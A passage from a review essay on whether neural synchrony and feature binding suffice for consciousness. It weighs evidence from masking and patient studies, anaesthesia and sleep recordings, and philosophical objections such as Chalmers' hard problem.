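Experiments on attention provide some independent support. If a cue appears at one end of a rectangle, people respond faster to a target at the other end of it than to one equally far away in a different rectangle. Attention seems to spread through the object. Experimenters have found the same advantage when continuous masking kept people from reporting or even detecting the objects, so the brain must have grouped the places that belonged to the same object. This kind of grouping is closer to joining points into a contour than to joining red to square.

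It also matters whether binding occurs without awareness or merely before it. Vogelsang, Menétrey and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the relationship between subjective perception and unconscious feature integration*, cite evidence that the brain integrates features over windows of unconscious processing lasting up to 450 milliseconds. If a person becomes aware of the bound features half a second later, the binding was unconscious when it happened, but someone who thinks binding suffices for awareness can reply that awareness follows after a delay. A counterexample would require binding features into an object that the person never becomes aware of.

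### Patients with neglect, extinction and Bálint's syndrome

Brain damage can leave people unaware of things for much longer than a mask could hide them. Some patients with neglect still respond to things they don't notice, like the woman who preferred the house without flames. But the flames could have affected her choice without her brain binding them to anything. Later studies of neglect patients also gave conflicting results.

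Extinction is a milder condition in which the patient can see a single object on either side but misses the one on the affected side when two appear together. Jason Mattingley and colleagues reported in 1997 that a patient missed fewer of these objects when they lined up with objects on the good side to form the corners of an illusory surface. This suggests that the brain grouped objects across the two sides before the competition that determined what the patient saw. But the patient saw the objects on both sides in the trials where grouping helped, so this is again better evidence for binding before awareness than for binding without it.

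RM, a man with Bálint's syndrome, is the most interesting case. The syndrome results from damage to both parietal lobes. People with it can see roughly one object at a time and are very poor at judging where it is. RM often combined colours and shapes wrongly, even when he had several seconds to look at them. In 1998 Ewa Wojciulik and Nancy Kanwisher showed him two words, only one of them coloured, and asked him to name the colour. People are slower to name the ink colour when the word names a different colour, as when "green" is printed in red. RM was slowed more when the coloured word was the conflicting one than when the other word was, although he could not reliably say which word was coloured.

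RM's case nearly passes the red square test. Two words were present, the combination of word and ink was arbitrary, and the pairing affected what RM did although he couldn't report it. This is evidence that the brain can bind features without the person being aware of the combination. But RM was aware of the colour, since he named it, and he probably had some awareness of the words. So his case doesn't show ad hoc binding in an object that a person is completely unaware of. He is also only one patient, and his damaged brain may not bind features in the usual way.

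### Hiding an object may also prevent binding

Other experiments have found that the brain registers unseen features but fails to combine them. In one, people identified a visible shape that came after either a visible or a hidden one. Each shape's outline was defined by the positions or the orientations of small elements. When the first shape was visible, people responded faster to a second shape of the same kind, even if different cues defined it. When the first shape was hidden and defined by position, they responded faster only if position also defined the second. The brain had apparently registered the elements but not the overall shape. Results for hidden shapes defined by orientation were less clear, which the experimenters attributed to connections between neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex.

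Masking may cause such failures directly. *Visual Feature Binding Requires Reentry* describes an experiment in which people saw six pairs of crossed bars and had to report the orientation of the coloured bar in one pair, which required binding colour to orientation. Four dots around that pair either vanished with the bars or stayed on for another 300 milliseconds. People were less accurate when the dots stayed on. The researchers proposed that binding depends on signals returning from later visual areas to earlier ones, and that the lingering dots interrupt these signals.

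Masks may disrupt binding as well as awareness, so failing to find binding in a masked object doesn't show that binding needs awareness. The attentional blink gives a cleaner comparison. When people look for two targets in a rapid stream of images, they often miss the second if it comes soon after the first, though nothing hides it. Researchers have found that masking disrupts how the brain assembles fragments into a whole figure, while the attentional blink leaves this process largely intact. So the brain can apparently assemble a figure that people fail to report.

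All this makes it more surprising that Keizer and colleagues still found binding when they used masks. The result also seems hard to reconcile with how one of them, Victor Lamme, has explained masking. In *The function of conscious vision*, Lamme (2015) wrote that cutting visual processing short, for example with a mask, leaves "no integrated end-result" and seemingly no conscious sensation, though the brain has still detected many features. Both could be right if the brain links one orientation to one location early, before the mask takes effect, and carries out more demanding kinds of integration later. In that case, the experiment provides little evidence about those later kinds.

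### The scene experiment and its replications

The best-known claim about unconscious integration concerned whole scenes. In 2011 Liad Mudrik and colleagues used continuous flash suppression to hide photographs, some of which contained an object that didn't belong, such as a watermelon in place of the ball in a basketball game. These scenes reached awareness sooner than normal ones. The researchers inferred that the brain had related the object to its setting before the person saw either.

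Mudrik, Faivre and Koch (2014), in *Information integration without awareness*, offered a different explanation. Perhaps the brain recognised the basketball game but couldn't identify the watermelon, because nothing in the scene led it to expect one. This difficulty might have drawn attention to the scene and brought it into awareness sooner, without the brain integrating the watermelon with the game.

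Later studies have not supported the finding. Pieter Moors and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016 and found no conclusive evidence that people process such mismatches in hidden scenes. Biderman and Mudrik (2018) reported that people can process the relation between an object and its scene implicitly, without noticing that they are doing so, but only if they consciously see both. Researchers have also largely stopped treating the time an image takes to break through as evidence of unconscious processing, because it may reflect what happens after the image starts to become visible.

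Hirschhorn, Kahane and colleagues (2021), in *Windows of Integration Hypothesis Revisited*, accepted that relating objects to scenes takes awareness. Mudrik co-wrote this review, the original study and one of the failed replications, which makes the change of mind more convincing. The review still found evidence for simpler unconscious integration, as long as the things to be combined are close together in space, time or meaning. Unseen elements that span less than about 3 degrees of the visual field can generally be integrated, while results above 4 degrees conflict. The review took each study's interpretation at face value, so it can't show how many of the positive results are reliable.

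The newest experiments give less support to binding without awareness. *Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness* (2025) reports five experiments in which people were shown pairs of related objects, such as a camera and a tripod, or unrelated ones, such as fireworks and chewing gum. When the first pair was visible, people classified a second pair 164 milliseconds faster if both pairs were related or both unrelated than if only one was related. When the first pair was hidden, the two averages were 1,415 and 1,414 milliseconds. Electrical recordings from 45 other people also showed no difference between hidden related and unrelated pairs. In a further group, pairs shown for the same 30 milliseconds but left visible produced a clear difference.

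None of these experiments tested feature binding. The brain could correctly join a watermelon's colour to its shape and still fail to detect that the watermelon doesn't belong in a basketball game. So the failed replications don't count directly against Keizer and colleagues' finding. They do show that impressive findings about unconscious integration may not replicate, which is a good reason to replicate the striped-patch experiment too.

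The 2025 results also suggest that the decisive test may be hard to run. The experimenters point out that the brain may be unable to process two hidden objects at once, or even identify one of them, whether or not it needs to relate them. If so, a hidden red square beside a hidden green circle might have no effect on people, and we would learn nothing about binding.

### Were the objects really unseen?

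Every claim of unconscious binding also depends on showing that people didn't see the object. Experimenters can test this by asking people what they saw or by making them guess a feature of the object, but both methods have weaknesses.

People who say they saw nothing may have seen something faint and decided it wasn't worth reporting. Amerio, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets*, tried to avoid this bias. They showed people pairs of slightly misaligned lines, either masked or shown for only 1 to 3 milliseconds, and measured visibility with a task designed not to depend on how willing people are to say they saw something. They found some signs of perception without awareness but no conclusive evidence of it. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) similarly raises the possibility that people who deny noticing an unexpected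 object, but can answer questions about it better than chance, were slightly aware of it.

Guessing is a stricter test if the experimenter asks about the right feature. In Emmanouil and colleagues' experiment, people guessed the hidden object's shape correctly 49% of the time. Seven people made 160 guesses each, 1,120 in total, so chance alone would produce a score within about 3 percentage points of 50%. Their score is decent evidence that they didn't see the shape. But nobody tested whether they could guess the colour, and colour and shape are bound without awareness only if the colour is unseen too.

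Dropping participants who score above chance is also risky. Some of those who remain will have scored low by bad luck and may see more than their scores suggest. A small priming effect could come entirely from them. This problem can create false positives but not false negatives, so it does not undermine the 2025 results.

These doubts apply especially to Keizer and colleagues' study. Their conclusion holds only if the patch was invisible on the trials that showed the drop in performance, because a small drop could come from a minority of trials on which people glimpsed the stripes.

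### Which kind of binding was it?

Even if the patch was invisible, its orientation and location may not have needed ad hoc binding. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to one orientation at one location. A neuron that responds to vertical stripes on the left already combines the two features, through the kind of connections that Crick and Koch considered inborn.

The pattern of response times can help distinguish these possibilities. If such a neuron is simply easier to activate a second time, people would be faster only after a complete repetition, say 480 milliseconds against 500 in the other three cases. The formula would still give a "cost" of 10 milliseconds, even though partial repetitions slowed nobody down. We can rule this out only if people are slower after partial repetitions than after complete changes. Even that wouldn't show that the brain formed a new link, because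 the same neuron could connect "vertical" to "left" when one of them revives the other.

Colour and shape are less open to this objection, but as Scholte and de Haan argue, many visual neurons respond to several features. A safer test would show more than one object at a time and use combinations that the brain is very unlikely to have dedicated neurons for, such as an unfamiliar shape in an arbitrary colour.

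Practice matters as well. Emmanouil and colleagues used only two colours and two shapes, which people saw repeatedly as visible targets. Their brains might have learned the four combinations and then recognised them when hidden. In that case the binding was becoming overlearned. Mudrik and colleagues suspected that consciousness generally plays this enabling role, setting up connections that later work without it.

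They cite an experiment with hidden chess positions. Strong players apparently registered without awareness whether the king was under attack, while novices didn't. But the hidden position had no effect on either group when judging whether a knight or rook stood on a white or black square. The experts had seen thousands of kings under attack, whereas the colour of the square under a rook hardly matters in chess. This is what one would expect if the unconscious brain relies on familiar combinations and can't easily form new ones, though one experiment doesn't prove it.

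### What the evidence leaves standing

The claim that binding suffices for consciousness is very probably false if it covers every kind of binding. The recordings from sleeping cats count against it, as do the unseen words and the striped patch. If the claim covers only ad hoc binding, it is doubtful but not refuted. RM's case is the best reason to reject this narrower claim, since an arbitrary pairing affected him although he couldn't report it. But nobody seems to have shown that a healthy person's brain correctly pairs the features of several unseen objects. Studies have also failed to find more demanding kinds of unconscious integration, which fits the narrower claim, but the signals from hidden objects may just have been too weak.

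This also limits what we can conclude about the synchrony theories from the evidence. Crick and Koch's 1990 theory allowed inborn and overlearned binding to occur without attention, so it is consistent with the cases of the patch and the words. RM's case is harder to reconcile with their theory and fits the gating theory better.

The experiments don't test the other two claims, that synchrony suffices for consciousness and that synchronous binding does. Keizer and colleagues measured behaviour. Emmanouil and colleagues recorded one brain image every two seconds, long enough for 80 cycles of a 40 Hz oscillation, so their scans couldn't show whether neurons fired in step. The 2025 study used electrodes, but the researchers analysed the size and pattern of the voltages and found no integration of hidden objects to explain. Colzato called synchrony the most plausible mechanism for the binding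 that partial-repetition costs reveal, but she based this on other people's recordings.

A defender of synchronous binding can therefore accept every positive result and attribute the unconscious binding to single neurons or increased firing rates. To challenge that reply, researchers could record from neurons that encode two features while a person or animal performs the partial-repetition task with hidden objects. They could then test whether synchrony between those neurons predicts how much partial repetition impairs performance on each trial, and whether disrupting only the neurons' timing removes the impairment.

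## Does synchrony continue when consciousness is lost?

The subjects in the experiments on awareness were all awake. Sleep, anaesthesia and seizures test more directly whether synchrony suffices for consciousness. If it does, synchrony should never outlast consciousness. Some kinds of synchrony weaken when consciousness is lost, but others continue or get stronger.

### The anaesthetised cats

Gray and Singer's 1989 recordings came from lightly anaesthetised cats, and an early objection to the theory was that oscillations in an unconscious animal can't have much to do with awareness. Crick and Koch answered that alert cats show similar oscillations.

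Their answer shows that the oscillations aren't just a side effect of the drug, but it doesn't explain what they were doing in the anaesthetised cats. Crick and Koch could still link these oscillations to consciousness, because they suspected that the brain might be partly conscious under light anaesthesia.

The recordings also raise a problem for the view that synchronous binding suffices for consciousness. The cats were anaesthetised, so if synchrony bound the parts of the long bar, either the cats were conscious of the bar or synchronous binding doesn't suffice. If synchrony didn't bind the parts, the recordings aren't evidence for binding by synchrony. A defender could say that only ad hoc binding suffices for consciousness, but the bar probably didn't need ad hoc binding, so the recordings still wouldn't support the theory.

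### Ketamine and propofol

Later researchers found gamma activity at doses used in surgery. Akeju, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Electroencephalogram Signatures of Ketamine-Induced Unconsciousness*, examined recordings from the foreheads of 12 patients who had received ketamine. The patients had stopped responding to commands and no longer blinked when someone touched their eyelashes. All 12 showed "gamma bursts", in which oscillations at about 27 to 40 Hz alternated with slow waves below 4 Hz. Gamma power increased most at 39 Hz, very close to the frequency that the 40 Hz theory is named after, where it was 7.5 decibels (more than five times) higher than during waking.

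Gamma oscillations on the left and right of the forehead also became more coherent, meaning more strongly correlated at the same frequency. But this is a poor test of long-range synchrony, because the electrodes were all at the front of the head and, as Akeju and colleagues acknowledge, the signal from one source can spread to several electrodes.

Unlike ketamine, propofol works mainly by strengthening inhibition between neurons. Ping, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity*, report that gamma power generally falls when propofol makes people unconscious. However, dense scalp recordings have also shown it rising between 25 and 40 Hz, notably in frontal regions. One explanation they give for the rise is that the drug leaves patches of cortex overactive by affecting certain fast-firing inhibitory neurons.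 Gamma activity above 40 Hz tends to be weaker, because inhibition in the wider network suppresses it.

So strong gamma activity probably isn't enough to make a brain conscious. But synchrony theorists such as Singer care mostly about whether distant brain areas are synchronized, which gamma power doesn't measure.

### Strong gamma in areas that are out of step

If the neurons in one area fire together 40 times a second and those in another fire together 41 times a second, an electrode over either area will record strong gamma activity. But the phase difference between the areas goes through a full cycle every second, so over ten seconds the arrows in the phase-locking formula point equally in all directions, and the phase-locking value is zero.

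Hwang, McNally and Choi (2013), in *Reduction in cortical gamma synchrony during depolarized state of slow wave activity*, found a milder version of this in ten mice. The mice walked on a treadmill until a mixture of ketamine and the sedative xylazine stopped them for about half an hour. Electrodes recorded from the motor cortex, the somatosensory cortex (which handles touch) and the part of the thalamus connected to each. Under these drugs, the brain alternates between active and quiet phases about one and a half times a second. In the active phases, gamma power at 30 to 50 Hz was higher than in waking in the motor cortex and about the same as in waking in the other three regions. But phase-locking between the two cortical areas fell well below its waking level and was no stronger in the active phases than in the quiet ones.

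The two measures diverged even more clearly in the first minutes after the injection. Gamma power in the cortex rose sharply just before the mice stopped moving, while phase-locking between the two cortical areas was already falling. Hwang and colleagues concluded that losing long-range integration may matter more for consciousness than changes in local gamma power.

That reading is fair for these two areas, but the motor cortex stayed about as closely synchronized with its part of the thalamus as before, so not all synchrony between regions weakened. The two cortical areas also hadn't fully regained their waking synchrony when the mice were moving again, though the mice still had some of the drug in their brains.

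### Long-range gamma in unconscious animals

Recordings from monkeys suggest the opposite. In *Large-Scale Information Flow in Conscious and Unconscious States* (2013), Yanagawa, Chao and colleagues placed electrodes over most of one side of the cortex in four macaques and anaesthetised them with ketamine and medetomidine, a sedative similar to xylazine. They measured Granger causality, which is how much the recent past of one signal helps predict another, and trained a classifier to tell waking from anaesthesia. Stronger interactions between 12 and 32 Hz indicated that the monkey was awake, while stronger interactions in the gamma band, from 34 to 100 Hz, indicated that it was anaesthetised. This was true of regions across the cortex, and the pattern was similar when the researchers added data from two of the monkeys under propofol and in natural sleep.

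Granger causality isn't the same as synchrony, and a third area that drives two others can make them seem to interact when they don't. Yanagawa and colleagues suggest that slow waves passing over the cortex may have entrained firing in many areas. They also note that their method detects only steady interactions. An awake brain might have just as much long-range gamma synchrony, but in short episodes that the method would miss. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that widespread gamma synchrony always brings consciousness.

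Two further experiments cast more doubt on that idea. *Accelerated Recovery of Consciousness after General Anesthesia* describes rats that received ketamine while already under another anaesthetic, isoflurane. Coherence between frontal and parietal cortex rose immediately at frequencies from 25 to 110 Hz. The ketamine also increased burst suppression, in which the brain's electrical activity goes almost flat between bursts, usually a sign of deep anaesthesia. Long-range coherence therefore rose while the rats were, if anything, more deeply anaesthetised. At higher frequencies, however, coherence was greatest when the rats woke up.

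Aggarwal, Brennan and colleagues (2019), in *Coherence of Visual-Evoked Gamma Oscillations Is Disrupted by Propofol*, studied the gamma oscillations that follow a visual stimulus, which are closer to what might bind an object's features. Propofol disrupted their coherence, but an equally potent dose of isoflurane preserved it. If equally potent doses leave animals equally unconscious, this coherence depends on the drug more than on consciousness.

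### Waking up without the synchrony

In most anaesthetic experiments, the animal both loses consciousness and has a drug in its brain. Dinesh Pal and colleagues found a way to separate the two. They had already reported that in rats, coherence between cortical areas at 85 to 155 Hz is high in waking and falls in both sleep and general anaesthesia, so it looked like a good marker of the waking state. In *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity*, Pal, Li and colleagues (2020) analysed recordings from rats that woke up while still breathing the anaesthetic sevoflurane. The researchers had woken them by delivering carbachol, a drug that mimics the neurotransmitter acetylcholine, to the prefrontal cortex. All the rats righted themselves or tried to, and four became fully mobile.

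The rats' gamma coherence didn't recover after the carbachol. At 85 to 125 Hz, it averaged 0.49 before the anaesthetic, 0.29 under it and 0.30 after the carbachol. It returned to 0.45 only when the sevoflurane was turned off. In other rats, noradrenaline delivered to the parietal cortex raised coherence in this band slightly, from 0.22 to 0.29, but none of them woke up.

This is good evidence that high-gamma coherence at its normal level isn't necessary for wakefulness. It is weaker evidence about whether synchrony suffices, because coherence in the rats that stayed asleep never came near its waking level of 0.55. A defender of synchrony theories could also say that a rat can stand up without being aware of much.

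### Seizures

In a generalised seizure, neurons across much of the cortex fire together, with about as much synchrony as a brain can produce, and the person usually loses consciousness. Ping and colleagues mention such seizures and deep sleep as states in which brain activity may be too rigidly ordered for consciousness.

One could object that synchrony during seizures is at the wrong frequency. In an absence seizure, when a person briefly stares and stops responding, the main rhythm is only about three cycles a second. But Gallotto and colleagues noted that faster gamma activity can also increase during seizures.

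A better defence is that seizures don't bind anything, because binding by synchrony needs some neurons to fire out of sync with others. Seizures therefore count against the claim that synchrony suffices for consciousness, but not against the claim that synchronous binding does. The findings in anaesthetised monkeys also leave the second claim standing, since nobody showed that the gamma interactions across the monkeys' cortex bound any features.

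### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "gamma" for different measurements.

| Subjects and drugs | Frequencies | Result during anaesthesia |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, ketamine | about 27–49 Hz | Power and coherence across the forehead rose |
| Mice, ketamine and xylazine | 30–50 Hz | Power stayed high in active phases, but phase-locking between two cortical areas fell |
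| Monkeys, ketamine and medetomidine | 34–100 Hz | Stronger interactions across the cortex marked the anaesthetised state |
| Rats, sevoflurane | 25–155 Hz | Coherence between cortical areas fell |
| Rats, ketamine added to isoflurane | 25–110 Hz | Frontal–parietal coherence rose |

The mice and the monkeys received similar mixtures of drugs, so the drugs probably don't explain why long-range gamma seemed to weaken in one and strengthen in the other, but the way it was measured might. Ping and colleagues describe a similar split in human research. When researchers measure whether gamma oscillations in two areas get stronger and weaker together, the areas look excessively coupled under propofol and in deep sleep, but when they measure the information that the two gamma signals share, coupling breaks down under every anaesthetic tested. Slow waves could produce this pattern by switching gamma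 activity on and off in both areas at about the same time. Its strength would then rise and fall together in the two areas even if the individual cycles didn't line up.

Slow waves can also hide gamma activity. Suppose gamma power is at the waking level during the active half of each slow wave and at half that level during the quiet half. Its average over the whole recording would be a quarter below the waking level, even though it hadn't fallen at all during the active phases. In the mice, an active phase lasted about a third of a second, long enough for 13 cycles at 40 Hz and longer than the burst of long-range synchrony that Melloni and colleagues found when people saw a word.

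Muscle activity can also contaminate gamma recordings, because its electrical signal overlaps with the gamma band and scalp electrodes pick it up. Ping and colleagues give this as one reason for the conflicting findings. But it probably can't explain gamma activity under anaesthesia. People's muscles are usually more active when they are awake, so contamination should inflate the waking measurements. The patients in the ketamine study had received muscle relaxants and still showed more gamma activity than at their waking baseline. The animal studies used electrodes inside the skull, which pick up much less muscle activity.

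### Unresponsive, but perhaps dreaming

All these studies judged consciousness by behaviour. Akeju and colleagues defined unconsciousness as not responding to words or touch, and mice were considered unconscious when they stopped moving. But people can have experiences without responding to anything, as in dreams.

Ping and colleagues therefore distinguish wakefulness from two kinds of awareness, external (of the surroundings) and internal (as in dreams). They class people under propofol anaesthesia as lacking all three. People under ketamine lack wakefulness and external awareness, but they often report dream-like experiences afterwards, as people do after REM sleep, the stage in which vivid dreams are most common. None of the 12 patients remembered their operation, but this doesn't show that they experienced nothing, since they might have dreamt or forgotten what they experienced.

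If the patients were dreaming, their gamma bursts aren't an example of gamma activity without consciousness and might even support a link between the two. Ping and colleagues note that gamma power stays high or increases in both REM sleep and ketamine anaesthesia. They also note that more gamma and less slow-wave activity at the back of the cortex commonly predicts that a sleeper is having an experience.

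But this defence of gamma power creates a problem for long-range synchrony. *EEG 40 Hz Coherence Decreases in REM Sleep and Ketamine Model* reports that coherence between cortical areas falls both in REM sleep and under ketamine. An earlier study found that such coherence was virtually absent in cats during REM sleep. If cats dream, they apparently do so without long-range gamma synchrony. If experience continues under ketamine, the low coherence suggests that long-range synchrony isn't necessary for consciousness. If experience stops, the patients' gamma bursts show that strong gamma activity isn't sufficient.

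Propofol and dreamless sleep are better tests because there is less reason to suspect hidden experience. The evidence is mixed, but it includes the frontal gamma activity under propofol and a finding, cited by Ping and colleagues, that gamma coherence within a hemisphere can be higher in non-REM sleep than in waking. On balance, the evidence makes it unlikely that gamma synchrony suffices for consciousness wherever it occurs.

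Patients with brain damage pose the same difficulty. In *It's Not Just About the Contents*, a commentary on Singer's 2015 account, Noreika cites a comparison of 75 patients in a vegetative state, who are awake but show no sign of awareness, with 68 who were minimally conscious. No measure of gamma connectivity distinguished the two groups, but measures at lower frequencies did. This seems to count against gamma synchrony as a mark of consciousness. But according to Ping and colleagues, about 15% to 25% of behaviourally unresponsive patients show brain responses to commands they can't physically carry out, so some of the "vegetative" patients may have been conscious.

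### Does only the right kind of synchrony count?

Defenders of synchrony theories have known for some time that gamma oscillations are often stronger under anaesthesia than without it. One reply is that synchronised oscillations are necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, and that their strength and synchrony determine the degree of awareness. The evidence for the claim about degree is the experiment by Fries and colleagues on cats shown conflicting patterns.

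A defender who replies this way gives up the claim that synchrony suffices, and the claim about degrees is hard to square with anaesthesia. If stronger oscillations mean more awareness, a patient whose gamma power has risen fivefold under ketamine should be more aware than before. The defender has to say that such patients lack some other condition, and its absence would then explain why they are unconscious. The cats in the rivalry experiment were awake throughout, so we can't use that experiment to identify the condition.

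Requiring synchrony to be *sustained* doesn't help much, because long-range synchrony lasted only about a tenth of a second when people became aware of a word. A strict requirement would exclude some of the best evidence for the theory. Requiring synchrony to be *widespread*, as Singer does, is more promising. This accounts for the findings in mice and for strong gamma activity confined to frontal areas, but it doesn't obviously account for the findings in monkeys, or in the rats whose frontal–parietal coherence rose under two anaesthetics.

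Singer could add that the synchrony must be precise, or must occur in certain frequencies or between certain areas. This would still be a claim that synchrony of some kind suffices, and it could be true. But the theorist has to specify the kind before looking at the results. If "the right kind" just means whatever kind disappears under anaesthesia, no recording from an unconscious brain could count against the theory. Noreika accepts that some form of synchrony might always come with consciousness, but wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence of such a form yet.

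Noreika also thought that restricting the theory to global synchrony didn't solve the problems raised by studies of awake people. Some tasks increase gamma synchrony globally, although people are conscious in the comparison conditions too. In Melloni and colleagues' experiment, people presumably also saw the fixation cross and the flashing masks, yet global synchrony increased only for words they could read. Global synchrony seems to accompany new contents that people are attending to, not consciousness as a whole.

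Singer (2015), in *State or content of consciousness?*, largely agreed. He wrote that he should have distinguished more clearly between what keeps a brain in a conscious state and what makes it process a particular thing consciously. He proposed that the conscious state requires complex, "high-dimensional" brain activity, which roughly means activity that can vary in many independent ways. Synchrony reduces this variety. If most of the cortex is already synchronized, the brain can't form many separate synchronous groups and combine them, so Singer considered global synchrony unsuitable as a background for higher cognition. On his revised view, activity in a conscious brain is mostly unsynchronized, and brief episodes of synchrony help to bring particular contents into awareness.

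This explains seizures and deep anaesthesia quite well. It also has some support from Ping and colleagues, who found that reduced dimensionality was among the more effective signs for distinguishing unresponsive patients from minimally conscious ones. But it doesn't save the claim that synchrony suffices, because complexity is a separate condition. A brain could meet it or fail to meet it whether or not the neurons for a red square were synchronised. Synchrony would at most determine what someone is conscious of, once something else has made them conscious. Singer himself gave up looking for a single neural correlate of consciousness.

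Ping and colleagues are similarly cautious about gamma activity. They think some types may be unable to sustain experience, and that what gamma activity indicates depends on the frequency, brain region and recording method.

Noreika suggested running a binocular rivalry experiment while an anaesthetic gradually makes the participants unconscious. Researchers could then check whether the synchrony that accompanies a change in what people see depends on the complexity of the rest of the brain's activity. To test whether synchronous binding suffices for consciousness, they would also have to show that the synchrony still binds features after the participants lose consciousness, and nobody seems to have done this.

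## Would explaining binding explain why anything is experienced?

Even if every experiment had found that synchrony and awareness always occur together, synchrony theories would still face an objection. Binding determines whether the red goes with the square or the circle, but it isn't obvious why it should also determine whether anyone experiences the red.

### Three levels of binding

The objection is easy to miss because people use "binding" for several different things. Revonsuo distinguishes three levels. At the phenomenal level, binding is the way the contents of experience are unified, so that the red and the square look like one thing in one place. At the neural level, it is the process that joins single neurons into groups that work together. At the cognitive level, it combines the results of separate specialised processes into a representation the mind can use for recognition and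 memory.

Crick and Koch defined the binding problem as the problem of how neurons in many visual areas "temporarily become active as a unit". The philosopher John Searle objected that this isn't the problem, only one possible approach to solving it. In Revonsuo's view, Crick and Koch meant the unity of a group of neurons and Searle meant the unity of experience. Both uses are legitimate, but an argument can slide from one to the other:

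1. People see a red square as one thing.
2. So the brain must bind the colour to the shape.
3. Neurons for red and square fire in step, which binds them.
4. So synchrony explains why people see a red square as one thing.

The argument moves from experience to combining information, then to grouping neurons, and back to experience. It needs two more premises. The first is that the brain combines information by grouping neurons through synchrony, which Roelfsema and others deny. The second is that people experience information as unified when the brain combines it this way, which experimenters studying synchrony mostly take for granted.

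Revonsuo also distinguishes binding that represents an outside object as a unit, whether or not anyone is conscious of the object, from binding that produces a unified experience. Dreams have only the second kind, because the dreamer sees whole objects that aren't there. He takes synchrony in anaesthetised animals to be a clear case of the first kind without the second. That assumes the animals are totally unconscious, which Crick and Koch doubted for light anaesthesia.

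### Unity and presence

Even an argument that stays at the phenomenal level may explain only the unity of experience, such as why people experience the red as belonging to the square, and not why they experience anything at all.

When phenomenal binding fails, experience usually changes but doesn't disappear. People who mistake a blue T for a brown one are still conscious of a coloured letter. Revonsuo quotes a patient with prosopagnosia, an inability to recognise faces, who could see the eyes, nose and mouth quite clearly, "but they just don't add up". People with akinetopsia see a moving object as a series of still pictures.

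These people were still binding a great deal. The eyes and nose presumably had the right colours and shapes, so we can't learn from these cases whether experience would survive if all binding failed at once. But the cases make it hard to say which kind of binding is supposed to make people conscious. Revonsuo thinks there are many binding mechanisms that work partly independently of each other. A theorist who says that binding produces experience has to pick one of them or explain why any of them would be enough.

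Researchers also disagree about how unified experience is. Revonsuo and Newman point out that Daniel Dennett considers the unity of consciousness an illusion. If he is right, there is no unity for binding to explain, though we would still have to explain the illusion. Either way, we would still want to know why there is any experience.

### The objection to the 40 Hz theory

The philosopher David Chalmers made the best-known version of this objection in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995). He separated the "easy problems" of consciousness from the "hard problem". The easy problems are about how a system performs functions such as integrating information, focusing attention or reporting its own states. Researchers solve them by finding a mechanism that performs the function. The hard problem is why any of this comes with experience.

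He compares experience with genes. Suppose someone says, "You've explained how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but not how it is a gene." That person has made a conceptual mistake, because storing and transmitting hereditary information is all it takes to be a gene. But someone who says, "You've explained how the brain discriminates, integrates and reports information, but not how it is experienced," doesn't seem to be making a mistake.

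Chalmers's first example was Crick and Koch's 1990 theory. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the oscillations bind features and help to store them in working memory. The theory offers no other basis for explaining experience through oscillations. But it assumes that binding and storage come with experience, so it can't explain why they do. Chalmers argues that details about oscillations can't help us unless we know why, and that if we did know, they would be "just the icing on the cake".

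The objection applies equally to Roelfsema's enhanced firing rates and to most of what synchrony theorists have added to binding, so it doesn't depend on synchrony. Chalmers also raises it against global workspace theory, asking why information should be experienced just because it is widely accessible in the brain. One could ask the same about a coalition of neurons that wins a competition, or a signal that gets through a gate. Hunt and Schooler largely avoid the objection, but only because they assume that all matter has some experience.

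The objection may not apply to anything Crick and Koch claimed, though. Chalmers didn't think they were trying to solve the hard problem. He quotes a 1992 interview in which Koch proposed setting aside subjective feelings for the moment, since they might not have a scientific solution, and studying awareness instead. Koch's example was someone who looks at a cappuccino, can say that it is a cup with liquid in it, and takes it when it is offered. If that is all "awareness" means, explaining binding, memory and the control of movement could explain it completely. The problem arises when readers think such an explanation also covers what it is like to see the cup.

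### Conscious behaviour

Martin Kurthen raised a related objection to the experiment on cats that saw conflicting patterns. As Engel and colleagues summarise it, neuroscientists can identify conscious states only through behaviour, including what people say, so their findings can help to explain "conscious behaviour" but not consciousness itself. Strictly speaking, the cat experiment established that synchrony correlated with the pattern the cats' eyes followed.

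Engel and colleagues mostly agreed. They suggested that researchers should perhaps talk about the neural correlates of conscious behaviour instead of the neural correlates of consciousness.

This concession may have been too generous. Kurthen's point applies to every experiment on anyone's consciousness except one's own, and we normally accept people's reports as some evidence of what they experience. The point is a good reason to be careful when interpreting experiments on cats, but it gives no special reason to doubt that synchrony matters for consciousness, since evidence for any rival theory would have the same limitation.

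### Sorting features and unifying them

The philosopher Eric LaRock makes a narrower objection in *Disambiguation, binding, and the unity of visual consciousness*. He accepts that synchrony and attention might disambiguate an object's features, but he finds it hard to see how either could fully explain why people experience those features as one object.

Synchrony may indicate that red goes with square, just as matching luggage labels indicate which suitcases belong together. But the labels don't turn two suitcases into one, and synchrony doesn't obviously establish whether there is one experience of a red square or two simultaneous experiences, one of red and one of a square.

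One possible answer is that being unified just means that the rest of the brain treats the features as a unit, so that, for example, a person who wants the red thing reaches for the square. That would explain what people can do with a red square. LaRock probably wouldn't accept this answer, because the dispute is about whether it also explains how the square looks to them.

LaRock's own theory is that a unified percept emerges from interactions between lower, intermediate and higher levels of the visual system, each of which organises information spatially. He proposes testing this with magnetic brain stimulation and masking, which could show that people need these interactions to see whole objects. But one could still ask how the interactions produce a unified experience, which is roughly what he asks about synchrony.

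Jones (2016), in *Neuroelectrical Approaches To Binding Problems*, also divides the problem into an easy part, how neural processes become unified, and a hard part, how this results in a unified conscious percept. In his view, binding theories have trouble with the easy part and don't adequately address the hard part. He thinks the brain's electromagnetic fields may help with both.

### The phenomenal binding problem in neural networks

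Some recent authors call the remaining puzzle the "phenomenal binding problem". Percy and Gómez-Emilsson (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, point out that the familiar problems of binding features, places or brain areas are all functional. They relate the phenomenal problem to panpsychism's combination problem, which they think arises for other theories of consciousness too.

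*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (Hoel, 2026) cites *The phenomenal binding problem for neural networks* (Percy and Agarwal, 2026) for the claim that a network's ability to combine information doesn't explain phenomenal binding. A network can easily have a unit that responds only to red squares, but we can't tell from that whether the network has a unified experience of a red square, or any experience.

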